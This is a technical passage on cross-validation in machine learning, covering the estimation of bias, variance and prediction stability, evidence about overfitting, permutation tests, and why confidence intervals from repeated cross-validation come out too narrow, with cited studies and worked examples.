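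For A, agreement is 100 per cent. Two repeats of B agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if B's predictions in different repeats are independent, its agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent. The averages of whole repeats differ less visibly, with A scoring exactly 80 per cent every time while B's average moves by about 1.3 points from one repeat to the next.

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
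|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Standard deviation between folds of 100 | 4 points | 4 points |
| Standard deviation between averages of whole repeats | 0 | 1.3 points |
| Pairwise agreement across repeats | 100% | 68% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of eleven | 80% | 98.8% |

The 68 per cent figure assumes independent predictions, which ordinary repeated cross-validation cannot produce. Two training sets from different repeats of ten-fold cross-validation share about 90 per cent of their cases. Shared cases can raise the expected agreement but never lower it, so a real algorithm with B's accuracy and variance would probably show more than 68 per cent. Low agreement is therefore strong evidence of instability, but high agreement could come from either a stable algorithm or nearly identical training sets.

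Unequal class sizes also raise agreement. Two classifiers that each independently label a random 5 per cent of cases as positive will agree on about 90.5 per cent of all cases. A researcher can allow for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each classifier predicts each class. In this example, chance agreement is also 90.5 per cent, so the observed agreement is no evidence of stability.

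Perfect agreement also does not show that the remaining error is bias. Suppose that an algorithm always finds the correct diagnosis, but a clerk has entered 20 per cent of the diagnoses wrongly. The algorithm would disagree with the same 200 recorded labels in every repeat, as A does. To tell a systematic mistake from a wrong label, someone has to check the cases where the algorithm disagrees with the label in every repeat.

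### Estimating bias and variance directly

*Estimating bias and variance from data*, by Geoffrey Webb and Paul Conilione, describes a version of cross-validation designed to estimate bias and variance. The report circulated from 2002, though later papers often date it to 2005. The method lets the user choose the size of the training set independently of the number of folds. The machine-learning program Weka implements it as *BVDecomposeSegCVSub*.

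1. Choose a training-set size m and the number of times to classify each case. Weka's default is ten.
2. Shuffle the dataset and cut it into folds.
3. For each fold, draw m cases at random from those outside it, train the algorithm on them, and predict the labels of the cases in the fold.
4. Reshuffle and repeat until every case has enough predictions.
5. For each case, calculate the share of predictions that went to each class, apply the formulas for bias and variance, and average over all cases.

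Weka also lets the user set the average proportion of cases that two training sets have in common. It prints the results under Kohavi and Wolpert's definitions and under Webb's, which are based on the most frequent label.

Kohavi and Wolpert's older procedure sets half the data aside for testing and draws all the training sets from the other half. Webb, Boughton and Wang (2005), in *Not So Naive Bayes*, used it with 50 training sets, each containing a quarter of the full dataset. They warn that such small training sets can be expected to favour naive Bayes, a simple method that treats measurements as independent within a class. The newer procedure tests every case and allows larger training sets, and Webb and Conilione found that its estimates were more stable.

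It can't escape the shortage of data, though. Two random training sets of m cases from a dataset of n share about m/n of them. Large training sets therefore overlap heavily, which makes the variance look too small. Small ones overlap less but have a higher variance than the algorithm would have with all the data. For the averaging algorithm, the two effects combine into a simple ratio:

measured variance / true variance with n training cases = n/m − 1.

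With 1,000 cases, the measured variance is a ninth of the true value when each training set has 900 cases, and nine times the true value when each has 100. The errors cancel at 500 only because this algorithm is an average, so they may not cancel at that size for a neural network. Webb reports that the type of training-set distribution in such an experiment can greatly affect the results. A variance estimate is therefore incomplete without the size of the training sets and the overlap between them.

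The limited number of predictions per case causes a smaller error. Kohavi and Wolpert showed that putting the observed shares directly into their formulas gives biased estimates, and they supplied a correction. Without it, the variance formula counts each prediction as agreeing with itself. With ten predictions per case, the estimated variance is then 10 per cent too low on average, so B's 0.16 would appear as 0.144, with the difference added to its bias. Pairwise agreement avoids this by comparing only predictions from different repeats. Domingos points out that the corrected bias can be negative.

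Noise is the hardest part to estimate. Estimating it requires several cases with identical measurements, or repeated labels for the same case, and most datasets have neither. Domingos followed earlier researchers in setting it to zero, which is reasonable for his aim of comparing algorithms on the same data. But an absolute figure for "bias" then usually includes any errors in the labels.

### Equal accuracy and different predictions

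Real algorithms can come close to the contrast between A and B. Webb, Boughton and Wang compared nine algorithms on 37 datasets, the largest of which, "adult", contains 48,842 US census records. On that dataset, naive Bayes and boosted decision trees had nearly the same error, at 16.8 and 16.9 per cent respectively. Boosting combines many trees, with each new one trained to correct the earlier ones' mistakes.

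Naive Bayes had a bias of 15.6 points and a variance of 1.1, while the boosted trees had a bias of 10.1 and a variance of 6.7. Under Kohavi and Wolpert's definition, the chance that two training sets lead to different predictions is twice the variance. Retraining would therefore change the prediction for about 22 people in 1,000 with naive Bayes and about 134 with the boosted trees. The training sets in this experiment shared half their cases on average, so training sets with no cases in common would probably produce more changes.

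The same pattern appears in the averages over all 37 datasets, though less strongly. Webb, Boughton and Wang introduced AODE, an algorithm that averages many simple probability models. Its mean error was 20.4 per cent, compared with 20.6 for the boosted trees. AODE had more bias (14.0 points against 11.1) and less variance (6.3 against 9.3).

An unstable prediction can matter more to an individual patient than the model's average accuracy. For models that estimate a person's risk of a health outcome, *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) recommends drawing many bootstrap samples from the original dataset, perhaps 1,000, and repeating every model-building step in each. The researcher then compares each person's original risk estimate with the estimates from the bootstrap models. The average absolute difference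 measures the instability, and a plot shows whose estimates change most. If doctors would treat everyone above a certain risk threshold, the researcher can also calculate the share of bootstrap models that would change each person's treatment decision.

In simulations and case studies, Riley and Collins found that instability was often considerable, particularly in models developed from small datasets. Their use of the bootstrap also eases the overlap problem. A bootstrap sample is as large as the original dataset, and the bootstrap gives nearly the right variance for the averaging algorithm. But some cases appear several times in a sample, so an algorithm that tunes itself by internal cross-validation may have copies of the same case in both its training and test folds.

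In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2024) applied a similar approach to classifiers of the kind that appear in fairness research. They trained many classifiers on resampled data and calculated the pairwise agreement described above, which they call self-consistency, for each individual. For some people, the classifiers split so evenly that the decision was effectively arbitrary. Overall accuracy would not have identified these people, because it can be high even when the classifiers split almost evenly on some individuals. Cooper and colleagues proposed combining the classifiers and withholding a decision in such cases.

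Predictions can differ even when the training data stay the same. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently in use. In several of their experiments, they retrained a neural network, changing only the random starting values. Networks that read retinal photographs performed similarly on ordinary held-out images, but their performance varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data.

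Ordinary folds come from the same source as the training cases, so they may contain no cases on which such networks disagree. Pairwise agreement would then be high as well. Stored predictions show instability only on the kinds of cases in the dataset.

### Whether stability can be tested from data

The remaining question is whether a better test, applied to the same data, could certify that an algorithm is stable. An answer would be useful beyond the study of individual predictions. For example, Bayle, Bayle and colleagues (2020) derived confidence intervals for cross-validated error whose guarantees depend on the algorithm meeting weak stability conditions.

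Kim and Barber (2023) treated the problem formally in *Black-Box Tests for Algorithmic Stability*. They call an algorithm stable if removing one of its n training cases and retraining changes its prediction for a new case by more than a tolerance ε with probability at most δ. A test of stability may run the algorithm any number of times on real or invented data, but it has no access to the algorithm's inner workings and makes no assumption about the population. The test must also be valid, meaning that it certifies an unstable algorithm as stable at most, say, 5 per cent of the time.

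The obvious test uses separate batches, each with n training cases and one new case. In each batch, the researcher trains the algorithm with and without one of the training cases and checks whether the prediction for the new case changes by more than ε. If δ is 10 per cent, an algorithm that just fails the definition will pass any one batch about 90 per cent of the time, and 29 batches in a row about 4.7 per cent of the time. Certifying stability at the 5 per cent level therefore requires the algorithm to pass 29 batches in a row, which takes about 29 times as much data as it trains on.

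Kim and Barber proved that, when the data include continuous measurements, no valid test of this kind can do much better. With only enough data for one batch, a valid test can certify even a perfectly stable algorithm at most about 5.6 per cent of the time, barely above the rate allowed for false certificates. A researcher who cross-validates on all the available data, and then trains the final classifier on all of it, has only enough data for one batch. With 2,900 cases, the researcher could test the algorithm's stability when it trains on about 100 cases, but not on all 2,900.

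The limit exists because an algorithm could behave perfectly on every dataset the tester tries and erratically on others. In *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, Luo and Barber (2024) asked whether the difficulty comes from continuous measurements, which allow infinitely many possible datasets. They extended the analysis to data of any type, including multiple-choice answers, and found that when data are limited, the only method that works for every algorithm is essentially an exhaustive search through possible datasets. Even 20 yes-or-no questions allow about a million patterns of answers for one person, so there are far too many possible datasets of 100 people for any computer to search.

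These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every algorithm and every population. Measured agreement is still some evidence of stability, since few practical algorithms behave erratically only on data that a researcher is unlikely to try. But a claim of stability from one dataset depends partly on an assumption about the algorithm, which the researcher should state.

Sometimes a proof can replace the assumption, because we know how the algorithm works. A five-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case by a vote among the five most similar training cases, so removing one training case can change the prediction only if it is among those five. If the removed case is chosen at random from 1,000 training cases, the probability that the prediction changes is at most 5/1,000, or 0.5 per cent, ignoring ties. This limit holds for any population.

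## Can cross-validation show that a classifier is not overfitting?

Researchers who write that a classifier is not overfitting may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The classifier has not merely memorized its training cases. The evidence is out-of-fold accuracy clearly above what guessing would give.
2. Its training accuracy is not much higher than its accuracy on new cases. The evidence is both accuracies, measured on the same fitted classifiers.
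3. A simpler or more regularized classifier would not do better. The evidence is a comparison with such classifiers on held-out cases. (Regularization is any change to training that discourages too close a fit, such as a penalty on large weights.)

A classifier can pass one of these checks and fail the others. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Without regularization, the network labelled every training image correctly and 85.75 per cent of the test images. Guessing would score 10 per cent, so the network had done much more than memorize. But its test accuracy was over 14 points lower than its training accuracy, and it rose to 89.31 per cent when they regularized the network by training it on randomly cropped copies of the images.

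### Ruling out mere memorization

An algorithm that stores its training cases and flips a coin for any other case has a training accuracy of 100 per cent. With two equally common classes, its out-of-fold accuracy is about 50 per cent, because each classifier is tested only on cases it has not stored. On 100 cases, it would get 59 or more right in only about 4 per cent of runs, and it would almost never get 88 right. An out-of-fold accuracy of 88 per cent therefore can't come from memorization alone.

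This argument holds only if the cases are independent and the researcher has not used the held-out cases to choose anything, such as the variables or the settings. Two photographs of the same patient are not independent, because a classifier that has memorized one may recognize the other in the test fold. If the classes are unequal, the classifier also needs to beat the accuracy of always predicting the most common class, which was 82 per cent in the survey of Bangladeshi shoppers.

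A classifier can have good out-of-fold accuracy even if it has memorized its training data. For example, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier memorizes the whole training set and gives each new case the label of the most similar training case. It can still predict well if similar cases tend to belong to the same class.

Training accuracy does not show whether a classifier is overfitting. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the labels of the training images with random ones, so there was no relationship between image and label to learn. The same network again reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images, but only 9.78 per cent on the test images.

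### The gap between training and out-of-fold accuracy

To measure the gap in cross-validation, the researcher scores each fitted classifier twice, once on the k − 1 folds that trained it and once on the fold held out. Then

gap = mean training accuracy − mean out-of-fold accuracy.

Curth (2024) notes in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* that Efron and Tibshirani defined the amount of overfitting as prediction error minus training error.

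Most fold-by-fold displays show out-of-fold accuracy but not the training accuracy needed to calculate the gap. If the out-of-fold accuracy is 88 per cent, the training accuracy could be 89 or 100 per cent, and the box plot would look the same. A plot of held-out accuracy by epoch has the same limitation, although a late fall in accuracy would suggest that training went on too long. Readers can see the fungus network's gap, 99 per cent against 95, only because the researchers plotted both training and held-out accuracy.

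A large gap between training and test scores does not by itself mean poor predictions. *Checking account activity and credit default risk of enterprises* (2017) describes two classifiers that used 30 measures of companies' bank account activity to predict which would default. Boosted trees had an AUC of 87.45 per cent on the training set and 79.80 per cent on the test set. A random forest had 79.45 and 79.85 per cent. The two classifiers predicted new defaults about equally well, despite the boosted trees' gap of nearly eight points.

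The forest's low training accuracy is also questionable, because fully grown forests usually score close to 100 per cent on their own training cases. The figure may come from out-of-bag predictions, in which each tree votes only on cases left out of its own training sample. Out-of-bag accuracy is closer to out-of-fold accuracy than to training accuracy, so comparing it with a test score would hide any gap between training and test performance. A paper that reports such a gap should therefore state how the researchers calculated the training figure.

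In other cases, a large gap does accompany poor predictions. *Identifying Predictors of Inpatient Verbal Aggression in a Forensic Psychiatric Setting* describes a random forest trained to predict which patients would become verbally aggressive. Its AUC was 0.94 on the training cases but only 0.60 out of bag (95 per cent confidence interval 0.52 to 0.68). The researchers attributed the difference to overfitting and used only the out-of-bag predictions after that. However, an out-of-bag AUC of 0.60 is poor whatever the training AUC.

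Errors in the labels can make a gap unavoidable. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give a short derivation. Let q be the error rate of the best possible classifier. A classifier that fits its training data perfectly has a training error of zero, so

gap = error on new cases − 0 ≥ q.

If 10 per cent of recorded diagnoses are wrong at random, the gap is at least ten points, however much data the researcher collects.

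### How a perfect fit can still predict well

According to a standard textbook, a model with zero training error has overfitted and will typically generalize poorly. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) cite this rule in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* as one that modern practice contradicts. Fitting the training data exactly is called interpolation, and the cases where it does no harm are often called "benign overfitting". Curth prefers "benign interpolation", because "overfitting" already implies that predictions suffer.

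Random forests show how interpolation can be harmless. Each tree trains on a random sample that contains about 63 per cent of the training cases. Fully grown trees reproduce the labels of the cases they trained on, so the majority that trained on a given case outvote the rest, even when its label is wrong. For a new case, different trees rely on different nearby training cases, so the vote is more like an average over several neighbours. One wrong label then affects predictions only in a small area around it.

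*Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation* (2024) describes random forests for diagnosing ovarian tumours that had training AUCs close to 1 and still performed competitively on test data. The forests had learned peaks of probability around individual training cases, which often had little effect on how well they ranked new patients. However, the paper's simulations did not support using fully grown trees to estimate each patient's probability of disease. A close fit to the training data can therefore harm probability estimates even when it doesn't harm the AUC.

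Belkin and colleagues found that enlarging a model that already fits its training data perfectly can improve it. They trained models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, increasing the number of random features that each model could combine. The test error first fell and then rose, as the textbooks predict. At 10,000 features, the model could only just fit all the training images, and it could not classify new ones. Beyond that point the error fell again, a pattern called double descent, and it eventually dropped below the lowest error of any smaller model.

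Their explanation is that a model with barely enough features has to use extreme weights to pass through every training point. A larger model can fit the same points in many ways, and the algorithm selects the one with the smallest weights, which tends to be smoother. In an example with ten data points, the overall size of the weights, after scaling, was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000.

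*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) demonstrates double descent in a linear model, so the effect is not unique to neural networks. It is less clear how often it matters in practice. Curth and colleagues found that the second descent disappears for trees, boosting and linear regression if complexity is measured by the number of parameters the model effectively uses. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that double descent is not expected when researchers stop training early, which they often do.

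Interpolation can still be harmful. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign overfitting from "tempered" overfitting, where predictions are roughly right but the close fit clearly reduces accuracy, and from "catastrophic" overfitting, where predictions are useless. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all the work on benign overfitting in neural networks concerns data with far more dimensions than cases. A study with 5,000 patients and 20 blood tests, by contrast, has far more cases than dimensions.

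### What a small gap implies about simpler classifiers

A small gap can be more informative than a large one. Suppose that a simple algorithm and a complex one each choose the rule with the highest training accuracy, and that the complex algorithm can choose any rule available to the simple one. The complex algorithm's training accuracy is then at least as high as the simple one's. The simple algorithm's accuracy on new cases is, on average, no higher than its own training accuracy. Putting these together gives, on average,

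simple algorithm's accuracy on new cases ≤ complex algorithm's accuracy on new cases + complex algorithm's gap.

If the complex algorithm has a gap of one point between training and test accuracy, simplifying it can raise test accuracy by at most about one point. A larger gap leaves room for a larger gain but doesn't guarantee one. Zhang and colleagues' unregularized network had a gap of 14 points, but adding only a penalty on large weights raised its test accuracy by just 0.3 points.

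The limit applies to accuracy, and only to algorithms that actually maximize training accuracy. It doesn't cover classifiers whose rules the complex algorithm can't represent. A small gap also isn't evidence against underfitting, because a rule that ignores the data has almost no gap.

### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how training and out-of-fold accuracy change as the training set grows. Some researchers also use the name for plots of accuracy by epoch, which keep the training set fixed. To draw a learning curve of the first kind, the researcher holds out a fold and trains the algorithm on, for example, a tenth of the remaining cases, then two tenths, and so on up to all of them. At each size, the researcher records accuracy on the cases used for training and on the held-out fold, then averages each over all folds and repetitions.

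A flexible algorithm can often fit every case in a very small training set, so its training accuracy is high and its out-of-fold accuracy is low. As the training set grows, accidental patterns become harder to fit and real ones easier to find, so training accuracy usually falls, out-of-fold accuracy rises, and the gap between them narrows.

If a learning curve ends with training accuracy at 95 per cent and validation accuracy at 80 per cent and still rising, more cases would probably help. If both have levelled off at 80 per cent, more cases of the same kind probably won't help much. The remaining error is mostly bias or noise, and the learning curve can't be used to separate the two. If an algorithm always fits its training cases perfectly, the two accuracies may never converge, because training accuracy stays at 100 per cent however good the predictions on new cases become.

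A plateau may also not last. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes how adding cases can make predictions worse when the model is near the point where it can only just fit its training set. This is double descent with the number of cases changing instead of the size of the model. A learning curve that ends near this point could be misleading about the effect of more data.

### The Swedish suicide-risk study

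Chen, Zhang-James and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting suicide attempt or suicide death following a visit*, used learning curves to argue that their model was not overfitting. Their data covered 541,300 psychiatric visits by 126,205 patients aged 18 to 39. They used 425 predictors from Swedish national registers to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt or suicide death within 90 days of a visit, and separately within 30 days. They set aside a fifth of the patients as a test set and used ten-fold cross-validation on the rest to choose the model, which averaged the predictions of four algorithms.

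As the training set grew, the training and validation AUCs converged at 0.88 for the 90-day outcome and 0.89 for the 30-day outcome. Chen and colleagues took the high AUCs to suggest relatively low bias, and the convergence to suggest low variance and "no model overfitting".

The evidence against mere memorization is strong, but much of it comes from the test set. The average patient made more than four visits, so a classifier could have scored higher in cross-validation by recognizing patients whose visits were spread over several folds. Chen and colleagues describe keeping each patient's visits together when they set aside the test set, but do not mention doing so for the ten folds, so the learning curves might have converged at an inflated AUC. The AUCs were again 0.88 and 0.89 on the test set, whose 25,241 patients were not in the training data.

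The convergence shows a small gap, but the researchers had partly selected for one. Their rule was to choose the model with the smallest gap if several had the same validation AUC to four decimal places. This probably made little difference, because the training set had 433,024 visits.

Finding out whether a simpler model would have done better requires a direct comparison. Chen and colleagues made several, and the simpler models they tried did nearly as well as the full model but not better. Their combined model had the highest validation AUC, but each of its four algorithms alone came close. They suggest that future researchers could use just one of the four, a penalized form of logistic regression that is easier to interpret. When they trained models on only age, sex, diagnoses and medications, the test AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.86 for the 90-day outcome and from 0.89 to 0.88 for the 30-day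 outcome.

The conclusion about low bias is weaker. The 5 per cent of visits that the model rated riskiest included fewer than half of those followed by a suicide attempt or death within 90 days. Some of these events may be impossible to predict from registers, and the model may have missed others because of bias. An AUC of 0.88 doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Chen and colleagues suggest that improvement may require better predictors and "higher model capacity", which is a remedy for bias. A steady AUC also doesn't show that each patient's predicted risk would stay the same if they retrained the model on other patients.

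### Validation curves over model complexity

A validation curve keeps the dataset fixed and varies a setting that controls complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree, the strength of a penalty or the number of training epochs. The researcher cross-validates the algorithm at each value, preferably on the same folds, and plots training and out-of-fold accuracy. This is the most direct check on whether a simpler classifier would do better. An invented example with decision trees might give these results:

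| Maximum depth | Training accuracy (%) | Out-of-fold accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 73 | 1 |
| 3 | 84 | 81 | 3 |
| 5 | 90 | 83 | 7 |
| 10 | 98 | 79 | 19 |
| No limit | 100 | 77 | 23 |

A researcher who had used trees with no depth limit would learn that they were overfitting, because a limit of five levels gains six points. The best trees still have a gap of seven points. Choosing the smallest gap would have led to a depth of 1, which has the lowest accuracy of all. (The 83 per cent is a slightly optimistic estimate for the chosen depth, because the same folds were used to choose it.)

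The curve has to cover a wide enough range of complexity. Belkin and colleagues also found double descent in random forests. They grew a tree until it fitted the training data, then averaged more and more such trees. A researcher who tried only single trees would miss the second fall in error. In Domingos's experiments, trees with no depth limit were often the best, so the most complex setting isn't always a bad choice.

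A fall in accuracy among the more complex models also doesn't show that they are fitting noise. Curth simulated data with 100 training cases and five measurements per case, and predicted each new outcome by averaging the outcomes of its nearest neighbours. An intermediate number of neighbours worked best even when the outcomes contained no noise. The single nearest case was often too different from the new one, and averaging several neighbours, which is a simpler predictor, came closer to the truth.

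A validation curve can't cover every alternative. If a researcher tries ten penalties on a neural network, for example, the results don't show whether logistic regression would have been more accurate.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates how high the cross-validated score would be if the labels were unrelated to the measurements. Ojala and Garriga (2010) studied two such tests in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*.

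1. Run the whole cross-validation procedure on the real data and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the cases, leaving the measurements as they are.
3. Rerun the whole procedure on the shuffled data, including any selection of variables and tuning, and record the new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say B = 999.
5. Count the shuffled datasets that scored at least as high as the real one. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1) / (B + 1).

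If four of 999 shuffled datasets score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since 999 shuffles with ten repeats of five-fold cross-validation require another 49,950 training runs.

Shuffling the labels keeps the class proportions the same, so the test accounts for the accuracy a classifier can get by guessing the most common class. The test also reproduces the overlap between training sets, which a simple binomial calculation leaves out.

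Rerunning the whole procedure on shuffled labels can reveal some mistakes in it. Suppose a researcher uses the whole dataset to pick, from 10,000 genes, the 20 that differ most between patients and healthy people, and then cross-validates. The selection has already used the labels of the test cases. If the researcher repeats the selection after each shuffle of the labels, the shuffled datasets will also score well above 50 per cent, and a real score of 90 per cent will look less impressive. If the researcher shuffles the labels only after choosing the genes, the shuffled scores will stay near 50 per cent and won't reveal the mistake.

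The permutation test can't detect when a measurement reveals the label. For example, the data may record a drug that doctors prescribe only after making the diagnosis. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the drug, so the shuffled scores drop to chance level while the real score stays high. The p-value will be tiny even though the classifier is useless for patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

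Related cases, such as patches from the same photograph in the fungus images, cause a similar problem. Shuffling the label of each patch separately gives patches from one photograph different labels, so recognizing the photograph no longer helps the classifier. The researcher can instead shuffle labels among whole photographs, so that all patches from one photograph share a label. If the classifier then scores high on the shuffled labels, it is probably recognizing photographs.

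A small p-value also doesn't mean that the gap is small or that the classifier is as good as a simpler one. With 10,000 independent cases in two equal classes, an accuracy of 52 per cent is about four standard deviations above chance. The unregularized image network would easily pass a significance test, although the version trained on cropped images was better.

Ojala and Garriga's other test shuffles each measurement separately among cases of the same class, instead of shuffling the labels. This preserves the differences between classes in each measurement but breaks the relations between measurements. If the real score is no higher than the scores on shuffled data, there is no evidence that the classifier benefits from those relations, and a simpler method that treats each measurement separately may do as well. In the multiple sclerosis study, if the researchers drew each simulated cytokine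 level independently, shuffling the simulated records in this way would not systematically change the score.

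## What does the averaged score estimate, and what does repetition add?

In the earlier example of ten repeats of five-fold cross-validation on 100 cases, the averaged score could describe any of three accuracies:

1. that of the final classifier, trained on all 100 cases;
2. the average for classifiers that the same algorithm would produce from many datasets of 100 cases;
3. the average for classifiers that it would produce from many datasets of 80 cases.

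The score estimates the average accuracy of classifiers trained on 80 cases, or n(k − 1)/k in general. This estimate is right on average because each test fold is a fresh sample for the classifier tested on it. Readers usually want a different quantity. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, point out that a data scientist about to deploy a model cares about that particular model, while a study of algorithms needs the average over training sets.

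### The final classifier and the average classifier

The distinction matters because the score may not rise and fall with the quality of the final classifier. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, proved that it does not in one standard setting, least-squares linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the measurements. Their proof assumes that the true relation is linear, the noise is normal with constant variance, and performance is measured by squared error. If the measurements stay fixed and only the noise in the outcomes varies, the cross-validated error and the true error of the fitted model are statistically independent.

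The proof uses the classical result that this model's estimated weights are independent of its residuals, which are the gaps between the outcomes and the fitted values. The true error of the fitted model depends only on the weights, and the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, so the two errors are also independent. The cross-validated error therefore can't show whether noise pulled the weights far from their true values. Cross-validating another dataset with the same measurements and new outcomes would be just as informative about this particular fitted model.

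How much this matters depends on the number of variables. If that number grows in proportion to the number of cases, the final model's error varies by an amount comparable to the estimate's uncertainty. If it stays fixed as the number of cases grows, the difference in error between the final model and the average one becomes negligible relative to that uncertainty.

The theorem covers only least squares. In simulations with logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the score and the final classifier's true error, but the score was slightly closer to the average error. The score also tracked the final model's error weakly with regularization. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues expect the difference between the average error and the final model's error to be negligible for many simple models but possibly substantial for flexible ones, such as random forests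 with many variables.

The score remains a usable estimate of the final classifier's accuracy, but a noisier one. In the linear setting, its expected squared error is approximately

bias² + variance of the estimate + variance of the final classifier's true performance,

and more repeats of cross-validation cannot reduce the last term.

### The effect of smaller training sets

As Kohavi found with two and five folds, smaller training sets usually make the score a little too low. Bates and colleagues give figures for ten folds. With 100 cases and 20 variables, logistic regression had an average true error of 28.7 per cent, and cross-validation put it at 30.4. In a harder problem, where even the best possible rule was wrong a third of the time, the figures were 39.1 and 39.6. (One sentence in their paper gives the bias the opposite direction, but their simulation tables all show cross-validation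 overestimating the error.)

The size of the bias depends on how steeply the learning curve is rising. If accuracy would increase by two points between 80 and 100 training cases, five-fold cross-validation on 100 cases underestimates the final classifier's accuracy by two points on average. Ten-fold cross-validation would have a smaller bias, and leave-one-out almost none. Repeating the procedure does not change the size of the training sets, so it does not change this bias.

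### Sampling variance and split noise

Imagine reshuffling one dataset without end and averaging all the repeats. The average would settle at a value M that depends only on the dataset. Another dataset from the same population would have another M, and the variance of M from dataset to dataset is the sampling variance. The score from a single repeat also scatters around M because of the shuffle, and the variance of that scatter, averaged over datasets, is the split noise. For R independent repeats,

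variance of Â = sampling variance + split noise / R.

O'Connell and Speiser (2026) show in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* that this formula is exact at every sample size. The result assumes independent cases, scores with finite variance, shuffles made without regard to the data, and an algorithm whose output doesn't depend on the order of its training cases. Unlimited repetition gives the researcher M, which is still specific to one dataset.

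Algorithms A and B both had an accuracy of 80 per cent on 1,000 cases, and both scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. A has no split noise, so its score varies only because the number of hard cases differs between datasets, whereas all the variation in B's score comes from retraining. Averaging over a hundred repeats would therefore reduce B's standard deviation to 0.13 points but leave A's unchanged.

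Real algorithms fall in between, often close to A. O'Connell and Speiser simulated 250 cases with yes-or-no outcomes and fitted a kernel smoother, which predicts from a weighted average of nearby training cases. They measured performance with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. With ten folds, the total variance of the cross-validated score was 1.02 × 10⁻⁴ and the split noise was 9.9 × 10⁻⁷. The square roots of these variances give a real standard error of 0.010, while repeats on the same dataset would differ by only about 0.001. Judging precision by the agreement between repeats would therefore overstate it tenfold.

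Split noise made up about 1 per cent of the variance there. For the AUC in the same simulation it was about 5 per cent, partly because each repeat compares a positive case only with the negatives in its own fold, and so uses only a tenth of the possible pairs. O'Connell and Speiser also tested one-nearest-neighbour regression on 25 cases with five folds, and their figures imply that split noise for a single repeat was larger still, at about a sixth of the sampling variance.

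### Error bars that shrink around the wrong value

Vanwinckelen and Blockeel (2012), in *On Estimating Model Accuracy with Repeated Cross-Validation*, tested what happens when researchers treat repeats as new data. They took nine public datasets of 3,196 to 48,842 cases and treated each as a population. From each they drew one sample of 200 cases and another of 1,000, and applied decision trees and naive Bayes. For each sample they ran ten-fold cross-validation once, ten times and 30 times, and calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals. They could then check each interval against the final classifier's accuracy on the rest of the population.

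Counting over both sample sizes and both algorithms gives 36 intervals for each number of repeats:

| Repeats | Intervals containing the true accuracy | Average distance of the score from it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 of 36 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 11 of 36 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 7 of 36 | 2.0 |

Ten repeats brought the score slightly closer to the true accuracy, and 20 more made no visible difference. The intervals became more than five times narrower because the formula counted each repeat's predictions as if they came from new cases. They narrowed around M, which is not the accuracy we want to estimate. In 21 of the 29 misses after 30 repeats, the true accuracy lay above the interval, which is consistent with the usual effect of smaller training sets. The counts are rough because there was only one sample of each size per dataset, but a drop from 29 to seven is hard to attribute to chance.

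### Why dividing by the square root of Rk fails

Many papers calculate the standard deviation s of all the fold accuracies and divide it by √(Rk), the square root of the number of folds tested. This is correct for independent measurements. But if each fold accuracy has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of N of them is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ) / N].

As N grows, the second part approaches zero, leaving only the first. The correlation is also hard to detect from one dataset, because an unusually easy dataset raises all the fold accuracies together and leaves their spread unchanged.

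Small correlations between single cases add up in the same way. For one repeat, write a₁ for the variance of one case's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), a₂ for the covariance between two cases in the same fold, and a₃ for the covariance between two cases in different folds. With folds of m cases,

variance of Â = [a₁ + (m − 1)a₂ + (n − m)a₃] / n.

The same classifier scores every case in a fold, so a poor classifier makes errors more likely on all of them. Each case is also in the training set of the classifiers that score the other folds. With 100 cases in five folds, the bracket contains 19 times a₂ and 80 times a₃. If both covariances were only 1 per cent of a₁, the variance would be almost twice what it would be if the scores were independent.

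Bengio and Grandvalet proved that estimating the three quantities from the results and inserting them cannot give an estimate that is unbiased for every population. The average product of two results estimates their covariance plus the square of the unknown true accuracy. Multiplying each result by itself, by others in its fold and by results in other folds therefore gives only three equations for four unknowns, which are the three quantities and the true accuracy. The theorem does not rule out methods that make further assumptions, accept some bias or train more classifiers.

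The usual confidence interval for a cross-validated error can be much too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 cases with 1,000 variables, of which only four mattered, and fitted a penalized logistic regression. They calculated a 90 per cent interval from the standard deviation of the 90 out-of-fold errors divided by √90. The interval missed the true error 31 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 10 per cent. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

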